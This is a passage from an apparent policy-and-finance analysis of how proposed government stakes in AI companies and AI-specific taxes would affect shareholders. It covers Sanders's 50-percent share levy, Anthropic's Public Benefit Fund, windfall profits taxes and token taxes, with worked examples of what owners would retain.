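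Warrants are harder to value because the state may never use them. Suppose the state also gets a warrant for another 5 percent at today's price. If the shares fall, the state will not use the warrant, and it costs the fund nothing. If the shares triple, the state buys at a third of the market price, and the fund keeps about 97 percent of what it would otherwise have had. A charity that holds AI shares for the small chance of an enormous gain should be wary of warrants, because they cost shareholders most when the shares rise most.

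### The 2026 talks with AI companies

On June 4, 2026, the Washington news outlet NOTUS reported that senior US officials had held preliminary talks with several large AI companies about the government owning part of them. Its three sources said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pressing the idea. He had proposed it to Trump in early 2025 and raised it with officials regularly since, according to GMT8 Press' *The United States has held preliminary discussions on acquiring stakes* (2026).

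Trump confirmed the talks the next day, aboard Air Force One. He described concepts under which companies would give "pieces" of themselves to the American public, and said his team would look into it. According to TechSpot, the companies would hand over the shares voluntarily, and the government would not buy them on the market. The returns might fund a dividend to American households. For existing shareholders, this is the case in the table's first row, where the state pays nothing.

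Altman had described where the shares would go in April, when OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, a state-run fund that would hold shares for citizens' benefit. It would pay some of the proceeds directly to citizens, so that people without savings would also gain from AI. Altman also talked to Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill to take half of the largest AI companies' stock came out in the same week as the NOTUS report (Fortune, 2026).

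In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth just over $42 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion at the time, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Portfolio May Be Getting A $42 Billion Upgrade* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides had agreed nothing. At November's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same stake would be worth about $62 billion.

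If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, Microsoft's stake would shrink from 24 percent to 22.8 percent, a loss of about $15 billion, and every employee and outside fund with shares would lose in the same proportion. If the OpenAI Foundation gave some of its own shares instead, the other holders would lose nothing directly, but the Foundation would have less to spend on charity.

As of July 2026, Anthropic had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

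No AI developer appears to have agreed to such a stake by early December. On December 3 the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to discuss an accord on AI safety. The companies promised outside auditors and internal controls, with deadlines in December and January, and the White House statement did not mention shares, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). finanzen.at's *President Trump Wants the Government to Buy Nvidia Stock* (2026) reports that Trump has raised the idea of a stake in the chipmaker, but that the government has not talked to the company or proposed a size or price. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have loved to own part of Nvidia but worried about legal trouble, such as accusations of insider trading.

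Other governments may follow. India's government has reportedly shown interest in a stake in Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages and gets state-subsidised computing capacity. The owners of a young company that cannot afford enough chips might gain more from such help than they lose through dilution. OpenAI has less to gain because it can raise $11 billion from private investors in a single round.

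### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could give to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI.

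No government owns or controls any of this. The fund is a limited liability company that belongs entirely to Anthropic, so Anthropic's board decides what it gives away. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofit organisations at Cornell University, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that a nonprofit foundation would have to pay out a minimum each year and publish its tax returns, while this fund discloses information voluntarily. The Long-Term Benefit Trust ultimately has the most influence over the fund, because it elects most of the directors.

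The fund still dilutes other shareholders. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that it has nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. Anthropic has also reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3 percent of the total, to match its employees' charitable gifts. The founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares costs the other holders nothing. People who bought at the listing in November knew about the fund, so the $83 price should have allowed for the first 5 percent. Earlier holders such as Amazon and Google bore that cost.

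The extra 2 percent steps matter more to later buyers. The first comes at about $124.50 a share, 50 percent above the listing price. If the shares rose tenfold, the total would depend on how Anthropic counts the steps. If each step requires a 50 percent rise over the previous one, there would be five, and the fund would own 15 percent. If each requires a rise of half the listing price, there would be 18, and the fund would own 41 percent. The other holders would keep about 89 percent of their value in the first case and 62 percent in the second. The first reading seems more natural, and the board can refuse any step. Anthropic also still owns the fund's shares until the fund gives them away, so the other holders lose the value gradually rather than on the day of the transfer.

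Anthropic can point to the fund when officials ask what the public gets from its success. This may not satisfy them, because the public has no enforceable claim. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

### Whether a small stake protects owners or invites more

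Altman's proposal makes sense as a kind of insurance. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* that OpenAI was trying to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over whether Americans should share in the profits. If voters receive a dividend from AI companies, politicians have a reason not to ruin those companies. A voluntary 5 percent stake also looks moderate beside a bill that would take half.

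Giving the state shares as insurance is worthwhile only if it substantially reduces the risk of a later seizure. Suppose that without a deal there is a one in five chance that the state later takes half of the invented company. The fund can then expect to keep 90 percent of the value of its holding. If the company gives the state 5 percent, the fund comes out ahead only if the gift cuts that chance to about one in ten or less.

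There are reasons to doubt that it would. The federal government already takes 21 percent of American companies' profits in corporate tax, which gives it a much larger interest in their success than a 5 percent stake would. It still tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor and forced Anthropic's newest models offline. A president also cannot bind a later Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Tad DeHaven, who follows the stakes for Cato, expects them to investigate these holdings. Intel warned that a court or Congress might one day declare parts of its deal void.

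*Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposes government stakes in AI companies and warned in June against nationalization. A company that hands over 5 percent on the grounds that the public deserves a share has accepted the principle behind Sanders's bill and can dispute only the percentage. The record since Intel partly supports this worry. Washington went from a few stakes to 41 in under a year and a half, and it is now considering a stake in the most valuable chipmaker. But it has mostly taken stakes in new companies, and there is little sign so far of it returning to the same company for a larger share.

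DeHaven compares the government to a referee who owns part of one team. If Washington owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would have a financial reason to favour OpenAI in contracts, export licences and safety rules. Anthropic's shareholders would then bear some of the cost of a deal they had no part in. A fund that holds both companies is less exposed to this risk than one that holds only Anthropic.

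Owners of a profitable company should therefore treat giving the state a free 5 percent stake mainly as a cost, and any protection it brings as a bonus. For this route, the fund can use a retained fraction of 0.95 in the ordinary case. In the bad case, the state later takes two more 5 percent stakes on the same terms, which leaves about 0.86.

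## The proposal to transfer half of the shares by law

While OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent stake with the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked Congress to take half of the shares in large AI businesses. On June 18, 2026, he introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would impose a one-time tax on these businesses, payable only in their own shares, and put the shares in a public wealth fund. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee. By August, Sanders was still its only sponsor, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

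### Which businesses the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's bill text covers far more than the largest AI companies, which Sanders describes as his target. It applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, their chips and other equipment, advanced robotics, or developing or selling AI models trained with at least 10^25 operations. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify, but so would Nvidia, the big cloud companies and many server makers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the number of such companies as the first practical problem with the bill.

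Sanders's estimate also implies that the bill covers many companies. He expects the bill's fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). If that is half, the covered businesses are worth about $14 trillion, nearly eight times what OpenAI and Anthropic were worth together at the time. An investment fund that sold its OpenAI shares and bought Nvidia instead would have gained no protection from this bill.

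A group with other businesses would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and only that part would pay the tax. If AI makes up a fifth of Alphabet's value, Alphabet's shareholders would keep 90% of the value of their holding. But Google's data centres would probably count as AI too, and if half of Alphabet's value went into the new company, shareholders would keep 75%, not counting the cost of breaking up the group in three months.

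The separation rule also bars non-AI businesses from holding an AI company, but it doesn't define how large a stake counts. If any stake counts, Amazon and Google would have to sell their Anthropic shares or move them into the AI businesses they split off, and even a charity that runs some other business might have to sell. Regulators would more likely apply the rule only to controlling owners.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive companies offshore. Under Sanders's proposal, however, a company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States.

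### What existing owners would keep

A 50 percent tax on shares can mean two things. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If the tax equals half of the existing shares, the company issues 50 new ones to the state. The state then owns 50 of 150 shares, and the existing owners keep about 67 percent of the company. If the state must own half of all the shares after the tax, the company issues 100 new ones, and the existing owners keep 50 percent.

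The bill uses the second meaning, setting the tax at the amount that leaves the Treasury with 50 percent of all outstanding shares after the company has paid. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by a conservative think tank, works through the same arithmetic. The fund's $10 million of shares in the invented company would be worth $5 million, not $6.7 million. A company that handed over too few shares would owe a penalty based on 60 percent, which would leave its owners with 40 percent.

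"One-time" is also a little misleading, because whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to give the state an equal number. Suppose the invented company pays the tax and then raises $50 billion from new investors, so that it is worth $1.05 trillion. The state owns half, or $525 billion, and the new investors will pay $50 billion only for shares worth $50 billion. That leaves the old owners with $475 billion. They have lost $25 billion, half of the money raised, and the fund's holding falls to $4.75 million. AI developers raise money often, and this rule would give them good reason to borrow instead. Heavy debts make a company more likely to need the kind of rescue in which shareholders do worst.

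Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing. Sanders promises more than $1,000 per person, which is about 5 percent of $7 trillion divided among all Americans. The source of the cash is less clear. The state's half of the invented company is worth $500 billion, and 5 percent of that is $25 billion a year. The company earns $30 billion, so the state would receive only $15 billion even if the company paid out its entire profit as dividends and kept nothing for research. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could regularly sell some of its shares. Other shareholders would then face either pressure for large dividends or a steady supply of shares for sale.

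### What the loss of control could cost

A seven-member commission would vote the state's shares and elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

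Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not profit. The state's directors could pursue these goals against the financial interests of the company and its other owners, and nobody could sue them for it.

With exactly half of the votes, the state could block any resolution but could not pass one alone. In practice, many shareholders never vote, so the state would win nearly every vote. At Anthropic, the founders would lose the most. A company must hand over shares of every class as tax, so the state would presumably receive a copy of the founders' special share, and their 50.1 percent of the general vote would shrink to about 25 percent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to share its power to elect directors with the state in the same way.

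The change would affect outside shareholders through the share price. Suppose the state's directors delay some models and keep staff whom managers would have cut, and profit falls by a fifth. The company is then worth $800 billion, and the fund's shares are worth $4 million, a retained fraction of 0.4. The one-fifth fall is a guess. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed the idea in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the academic article behind the bill, accept that investors would put less money into AI and that public directors might pause some development. They did not envision the state holding a controlling stake.

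The damage may be smaller because the state would bear half of any fall in value. That would also make the state less likely to ban the company's products or put a special tax on its profits.

### Whether the levy is a tax or a taking

If courts regarded the levy as a tax, the government would owe shareholders nothing. If they regarded it as a taking, the government would owe them the value of the shares it took, around $500 billion for the hypothetical company alone, and the plan would no longer raise much money.

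Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argues in Reason that the transfer is plainly a taking. Shares are private property, and taking half of someone's property is as much a taking as taking all of it. He says calling the transfer a tax doesn't change this, because the government could then take over a house by demanding an in-kind tax payable in rights to use the land. He adds that Sanders openly wants control, whereas an ordinary tax takes money and leaves the owner in charge.

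Somin wrote before Sanders released the text, which requires companies to issue new shares rather than hand over existing ones. The best reply to Somin relies on that detail. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares dilutes the value of existing shares but does not confiscate them. Owners lose as much as if the government had taken half their shares, but the distinction might matter legally because courts usually treat a fall in the value of property more leniently than the loss of the property itself.

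Bearer-Friend and Polcz also cite a precedent for taxes paid in something other than money. In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland levy that required oyster packers to give the state 10 percent of their empty shells or the equivalent in money. The state put the shells back in Chesapeake Bay for young oysters to grow on.

That precedent is weaker than it looks. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California family's refusal to hand over part of its raisin crop under a federal price-support scheme, which demanded 47 percent of growers' crops in one of the years at issue. The Court held that the demand was a taking, even though growers kept a right to some of the sale proceeds. It also held that the government could not make the handover a condition of selling raisins across state lines, as SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department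 of Agriculture* (2015) summarises. The government's lawyers cited the oyster case, but the Court distinguished it because wild oysters had belonged to Maryland in the first place, whereas raisins belong to the people who grow them. Sanders's bill partly answers this by declaring AI a public resource, but a declaration by Congress would not bind a court.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think their biggest obstacle is fungibility, meaning whether units of the thing owed are interchangeable. On one reading of the case law, a general levy payable in interchangeable things, above all money, is a tax, while a demand for particular property is a taking. They argue that listed shares are almost as good as cash, but no court has tested this argument. It would be harder to make for OpenAI, whose shares have no public market.

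The wording of Sanders's bill makes the problem worse, because a company could not pay in cash or with its own shares bought on the market, and the bill does not state the debt in dollars. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted that a government may seize property to collect a tax, but held that it may not keep more than the taxpayer owes. Under Sanders's bill, a court would have no separate amount owed to compare with the value of the shares.

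As drafted, the levy looks more like the raisin scheme than a tax, and Somin's argument is the stronger one. In a new version, Congress could meet several of his objections by setting the levy in dollars, letting companies choose between cash and shares, and taking non-voting shares.

Shareholders might find it hard to win this argument, though. After the AIG ruling, a claim over newly issued shares probably belongs to the company, so its board would have to sue. Once the company had handed over the shares, the government's directors would sit on that board, so the company would want to sue first. But the Anti-Injunction Act, a federal law from 1867, generally bars suits to stop the government from collecting a tax. The company would have to persuade a judge that the levy was not really a tax, or that its case deserved an exception.

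Somin also thinks the government could get around the Takings Clause by pressing companies to give up shares "voluntarily", as it did with Intel. He considers such pressure legally doubtful too, but less obviously unconstitutional.

### Whether the tax must be apportioned among the states

A court that accepted the levy as a tax would still have to decide whether it is direct or indirect. The Constitution requires indirect taxes, such as import duties and excises (taxes on goods or activities), to be uniform across the country, and it requires Congress to apportion direct taxes among the states by population. Justice Clarence Thomas (2024) gives an example of apportionment in *Moore v. United States*, a case about foreign profits. If Congress taxes houses and two states of equal population owe $100 each, owners pay $1 a house in a state with 100 houses and $10 a house in a state with 10.

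Apportioning Sanders's tax among the states by population would make it unworkable. California has about 12 percent of the population and is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The other states would have to supply 88 percent of a $7 trillion tax on AI companies, and some have hardly any AI companies to tax.

The question is therefore whether the tax is direct. Sanders calls it an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and the older cases give him some support. In a 1796 case about a carriage tax, three justices suggested that only taxes on people as such and on land were direct. In 1869 the Court held that a tax on an insurance company's business was not direct. In *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911) it upheld an unapportioned excise on doing business as a corporation. Ari Glogower (2024), a tax law scholar, argues that the Court should go back to reading apportionment narrowly,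 because the framers never meant it to block the taxing power in this way.

The opposing cases are more recent and perhaps closer to the facts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *More on Moore* stresses that the Court, in its 2012 decision on health insurance, remarked that it had continued to treat taxes on personal property as direct, and shares are personal property. The tax in *Flint* was also 1 percent of a corporation's income above $5,000, whereas Sanders's would be measured by ownership of the whole company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax, though it could count as an excise, probably has the economic effect of a property tax.

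The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 lets Congress tax incomes without apportioning the tax among the states, but this would hardly help Sanders, because his levy falls on a company's whole value, including the money shareholders put in, rather than on gains.

The Supreme Court left the most relevant questions open in *Moore*. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned shares in a foreign company that had reinvested its profits, and in 2017 Congress taxed American shareholders on such profits. The Moores paid $14,729 and sued, arguing that they had never received any income. In June 2024 the Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that the company had received the income and that Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. It did not decide whether a gain must be realised, meaning actually received by somebody, before Congress can tax it as income. It also said expressly that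 its ruling did not address taxes on holdings, wealth or net worth, the category closest to the Sanders bill.

Four justices thought the Constitution requires realisation. Thomas dissented, joined by Neil Gorsuch, while Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito voted to uphold the tax. The question would matter a great deal if Congress dropped the transfer of shares and instead taxed shareholders every year on the rise in their price. It matters less for the present bill, whose validity depends on whether it is an excise.

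### How to read a bill that is unlikely to pass

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Sanders would have to introduce it again. He told NPR that he plans several AI bills next year (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). In early December he called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*). Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, but until January 2029 President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

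Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies and prefers this to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law under Republican control, but reports support within the industry for letting the public share in AI profits. Support for that general idea does not imply support for a mandatory transfer of half the shares. For shareholders, the bill as written is mainly a risk for 2029 and later.

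Until then, the bill matters mostly in negotiations. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, write that Altman and Trump "scrambled to compete" with it by offering their own plans. That overstates its influence, because Altman had been urging Trump to support a public stake since early 2025. But after this bill, a later one for 10 or 20 percent could look like a compromise, when a year ago it would have seemed extreme. Altman met Sanders after the announcement and agreed with some public ownership, though not half.

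Lawmakers can also use companies' own offers to argue for the transfer. Sanders cites OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund and Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund in the bill's formal findings as evidence that the industry agrees with him.

The bill's legal weakness limits how much a company should give up to avoid it. Giving away a 5 percent stake is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of losing half the shares by about ten percentage points. The bill has one sponsor and would have to survive a veto and then the Supreme Court, so the risk is probably lower than that already. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a statute would be predictable and would protect companies from private deals and sudden orders such as the one that took Fable offline. But 50 percent is a great deal to give up for predictability, and a statute creating the fund would not stop the Commerce Department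 from issuing another such order.

Shareholders judging a future version should check more than the headline percentage, because other terms can cost them as much. They should check the state's voting rights, as with any government stake, and also whether the percentage applies to the shares before or after the new issue and whether the state gets free shares every time the company raises money.

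If Congress passed a milder version that gave the state 15 percent of the shares and no votes, the fund would keep 0.85 of its value, which is a reasonable figure for the ordinary case on this route. In the bad case, where the bill passes as written, the courts uphold it and the commission's decisions reduce profits by a fifth, the fund would keep 0.4 of its value.

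## Windfall profits taxes and other taxes aimed at AI

Sanders's levy is legally weak largely because companies would have to pay it in shares. A tax payable in money would be legally stronger. The Sixteenth Amendment covers a tax on profit, and a tax on sales or electricity is an ordinary excise. As with any valid tax, shareholders would get no compensation.

A windfall profits tax, also called an excess profits tax, applies to profit above a level the law defines as normal. A token tax applies to the volume of text or other data that AI models process, whether or not the seller makes a profit. For shareholders, what is taxed can matter more than the rate. An AI company with large sales and small profits might owe nothing under a 50 percent windfall tax but lose half its earnings to a 5 percent tax on sales.

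### How a windfall profits tax works

The usual formula is:

tax = rate × (profit − normal return × capital)

Capital is the money invested in the business, and the normal return is the yearly percentage investors may earn on it before the tax starts. Suppose the invented company's profit grows from $30 billion to $100 billion a year, on capital of $300 billion. With a normal return of 10 percent, the first $30 billion is exempt, and a 50 percent tax on the other $70 billion comes to $35 billion.

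If the tax were permanent, the owners would keep 0.65 of the value of their shares. The ordinary 21 percent corporate tax doesn't change that fraction if the company can deduct the windfall tax from its taxable income. If it can't, the owners get $44 billion a year instead of the $79 billion they would get without the windfall tax, and the fraction drops to 0.56.

The definition of capital can matter more than the rate. Here is the same company, with the same profit, under four definitions:

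| What the law counts as capital | Capital | Tax | Retained fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings and equipment only | $100 billion | $45 billion | 0.55 |
| All the money investors put in | $300 billion | $35 billion | 0.65 |
| That money plus past research spending | $500 billion | $25 billion | 0.75 |
| The market value of the shares | Over $1 trillion | Nothing | 1 |

AI companies would probably fight hardest over how research is counted. Accountants mostly treat it as an expense in the year it happens, so a company can spend $200 billion developing models and show almost none of it as capital.

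Anthropic's accounts show how wide the range could be. thezvi quotes its filing as saying it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, and it expected to keep about $117 billion more from the November share sale. If a law counted all $258 billion, Anthropic could earn nearly $26 billion a year before owing any windfall tax. If the law subtracted accumulated losses, which stood at $132.9 billion in June, the exempt amount would fall to about $12.5 billion. Yet $113.2 billion of those losses were non-cash losses from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable.

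Some laws define normal profit by what the company earned in earlier years. Under that method, an AI company that lost money until recently would have a normal profit of zero, so the whole $100 billion would count as a windfall.

The formula also taxes risky businesses more heavily than steady ones. A company with an even chance of earning $200 billion or nothing has an average profit of $100 billion. It would owe $85 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of $42.5 billion, while a company certain to earn $100 billion would owe $35 billion. Letting companies set bad years against good ones would narrow the gap but would not help investors whose company failed before having a good year. Someone who backed five AI developers, of which one survived, would need the survivor's profit to make up for the other four, and a 10 percent return on the survivor's capital alone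 would not do that.

### How companies shrink the taxable profit

The easiest way to avoid a tax on profit is to spend more. With a 50 percent windfall tax and a 21 percent corporate tax on the rest, each extra dollar of deductible spending costs the owners about 40 cents. A company that brought a $20 billion training run forward from next year would cut this year's windfall tax by $10 billion. Managers would also care less about waste, and shareholders would pay about 40 cents of each dollar wasted.

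A company can also reduce its windfall tax by buying capital. Suppose the invented company takes over a data centre business with $200 billion of capital that earns 5 percent a year. Its profit rises to $110 billion, but its capital rises to $500 billion, so its windfall tax falls from $35 billion to $30 billion. Low-profit businesses with a lot of capital would become attractive to AI companies purely for tax reasons.

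A company could also move profit abroad. If a foreign subsidiary owned the model weights and charged the American company $20 billion a year to use them, the tax would fall by $10 billion, unless the law counted the whole group's profit.

### What earlier windfall taxes raised

The United States first taxed excess profits on a large scale during the First World War. For 1918, Congress set rates of 30 percent on profit above roughly 8 percent of invested capital and 65 percent on profit above 20 percent of it. The tax brought in nearly $7 billion before Congress ended it in 1921. The law limited how much a company could count for patents and goodwill in its invested capital, and that part of the definition would matter most to an AI company today.

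During the Second World War, companies could calculate their normal profit for the US excess profits tax as either a percentage of their capital or their average earnings from 1936 to 1939. The top rate started at 50 percent in 1940 and reached 95 percent by 1944, and the tax raised roughly $40 billion. Because advertising was deductible, at the highest rates it cost companies only a few cents per dollar spent, and many advertised even when they had nothing to sell to civilians. Congress abolished the tax soon after the war, brought it back at 30 percent during the Korean War, and let it lapse at the end of 1953.

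The crude oil windfall profit tax of 1980 was a tax on the price of oil, not on profit. It took up to 70 percent of the difference between the price of a barrel and a base price set by law, with lower rates for newly discovered oil. Forecasters expected it to raise about $393 billion by 1990. It raised about $80 billion before Congress repealed it in 1988, and only about half of that was a net gain, because oil companies deducted the tax from their taxable income. Forecasters had assumed that oil would keep getting more expensive, but prices fell for years and then collapsed in 1986. The Congressional Research Service later estimated that the tax had cut domestic production by 1 to 8 percent.

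That shortfall should not reassure shareholders much. The tax took little from oil companies in its last years because they were selling oil cheaply.

Britain's levy on North Sea oil and gas has followed a similar course since 2022. It began at 25 percent on top of an existing 40 percent, and the government raised it to 35 percent in 2023 and 38 percent in late 2024. The levy does not exempt a normal return, but it gave companies relief for investment. At first, £100 spent on new production cut a company's tax by about £91. Shell said in October 2022 that it had not yet paid any of the levy because of its investments. In November 2022 the government expected the levy to raise about £40 billion over six years. It raised about £2.6 billion in its first financial year and £3.6 billion in the next, as energy prices fell.

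Ministers also promised at first to drop the levy by the end of 2025, then extended it several times, eventually to March 2030. Wartime taxes in the United States ended with the wars, but no comparable event marks the end of an AI boom, so a shareholder can't assume that a "temporary" AI tax would be short.

### Why a profits tax would take little today

The invented company, with its present profit of $30 billion on capital of $300 billion, would owe no windfall tax because it earns exactly the normal return. Real AI developers are further from owing the tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

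Anthropic may be closer to paying than that suggests. According to thezvi, who regards the company as profitable, its loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026 included $72 billion of accounting charges, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, or about $1.85 billion of adjusted operating profit. Four such quarters would total $7.4 billion, which is still below the exempt amount under either definition of capital above. American companies can also use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of their taxable income, so Anthropic's ordinary corporate tax would also be low at first.

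A windfall tax on the whole industry would therefore reach its suppliers first. Nvidia designs chips but outsources manufacturing, so it earns very large profits on relatively little capital, and the formula taxes such businesses most heavily. Ramzanali counts Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the six largest recipients of federal tax breaks in 2025, with $75 billion between them. By the figures he cites, Amazon paid an effective federal rate of 1.4 percent and Alphabet 7.9 percent. Congress could raise more from these companies by ending the breaks, which include the immediate deduction of equipment costs, than by creating a new tax. A fund that moved from OpenAI to Amazon to avoid a windfall tax would be more exposed to the loss of those breaks.

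Strong profits at AI companies could quickly change the politics of taxing them. Andrew Lautz of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, says in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that such profits could be another signal for policymakers to get involved. Because profits are the main condition for a windfall tax, the profits that shareholders are waiting for would also raise the risk of one.

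### Taxes that start before the profits

A tax on sales takes effect immediately. Anthropic has an 11 percent margin, so if it could not raise its prices, a 5 percent tax on revenue would take $5 of the $11 it earns on every $100 of sales, or about 45 percent of its operating profit. The invented company, with its 50 percent margin, would lose $3 billion of its $30 billion operating profit, or a tenth. Companies that had cut prices or spent heavily on computing to win customers would be hit hardest.

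Several proposals from 2026 would tax AI. Ramzanali lists 34 taxes, sorted by who would pay them, without recommending any particular one. Ten fall on data centres. Others fall on chips, data, employers who automate, or AI companies and their products. The last group includes a tax on AI revenue, a token tax and a windfall profits tax. He notes that majorities support new taxes on AI in polls, including 64 percent of battleground-state voters in one October survey.

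Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants to tax the energy that AI data centres use, according to *Warren for TIME* (Warren's office, 2026). Roll Call reports that she proposed this alongside a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax.

Virginia already taxes data centres' electricity. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028, and the state returns anything it collects above $600 million a year, according to *The AI Mirror* (2026), a trade report. The tax on a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year would be about $96 million. If a federal tax copied Virginia's rate and the invented company ran its models on five gigawatts, the company would pay about $480 million a year, or 1.6 percent of its profit. At ten times that rate, it would pay 16 percent. A state tax is easier to avoid than a federal one, because a company can build its next data centre in another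 state.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a token tax in August, in a bill that Thomson Reuters calls the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. His office argues that the tax would be practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. In an interview that TaxProf Blog reproduces, Casar explained that the bill would tax tokens or AI revenue, whichever measure is higher, to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The rate would start low and rise if AI caused serious job losses, which is also when shares in AI companies should be most valuable.

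The revenue measure, as a percentage of the price, also avoids a problem with a fixed charge per token, which stays the same when prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens and pays a tax of 50 cents on them, or 5 percent. If the price fell 200-fold, to 5 cents, the tax would be ten times the price. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum raises a more basic objection to a charge per token in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), asking how an official would identify a single token.

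Other proposals are less specific. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, would set the money aside for workers who lose their jobs to AI and decide later exactly how to spend it. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants to tax robots and tokens and points out that employers pay payroll taxes when they hire a person, as Fortune (2026) reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees. Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" suggests taxing the industry's profits or its revenue but doesn't choose between them, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes taxes aimed only at AI. Depending on that choice, Anthropic's shareholders could face no tax or lose nearly half the profit.

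### Bridgewater's plan

Bridgewater, one of the world's biggest hedge funds, wants a much heavier tax than 5 percent of sales. Its plan comes from *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, by Greg Jensen, Nir Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario (Bridgewater *Research & Insights*, August 4, 2026). According to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits*, a 35 percent token tax could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them to citizens. Jensen prefers shares to cash payments because politicians would then have less control over when people benefit.

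If the $600 billion is a yearly figure, customers would have to spend about $1.7 trillion a year on AI, roughly 25 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales of $67 billion. If the $600 billion is a total for the years up to 2030, it is much easier to reach. At November's valuations, $600 billion would buy about a fifth of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Unlike Sanders, Bridgewater would have the state pay for its shares. This helps owners who want to sell, but it doesn't refund the tax to those who keep their shares. The hypothetical company would owe $21 billion on sales of $60 billion, and if it could not raise prices, its profit would fall from $30 billion to $9 billion. The government could then buy $21 billion of its shares at the market price, but that price would be far lower because profit per share would have fallen by 70%. The state's purchases might raise the price a little.

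According to *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026), critics doubt that officials could measure AI use in order to tax it, and ask whether buying AI shares would amount to more public support for the industry. Bridgewater admits that the taxes and rules it proposes would apply to it. Observers note that it could also gain, since it invests in AI and would benefit if the public resisted the technology less.

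### Who bears each tax

The company that pays a tax may not bear its full cost. If it raises its prices, its customers bear part of the cost, and if it orders fewer chips, so do its suppliers.

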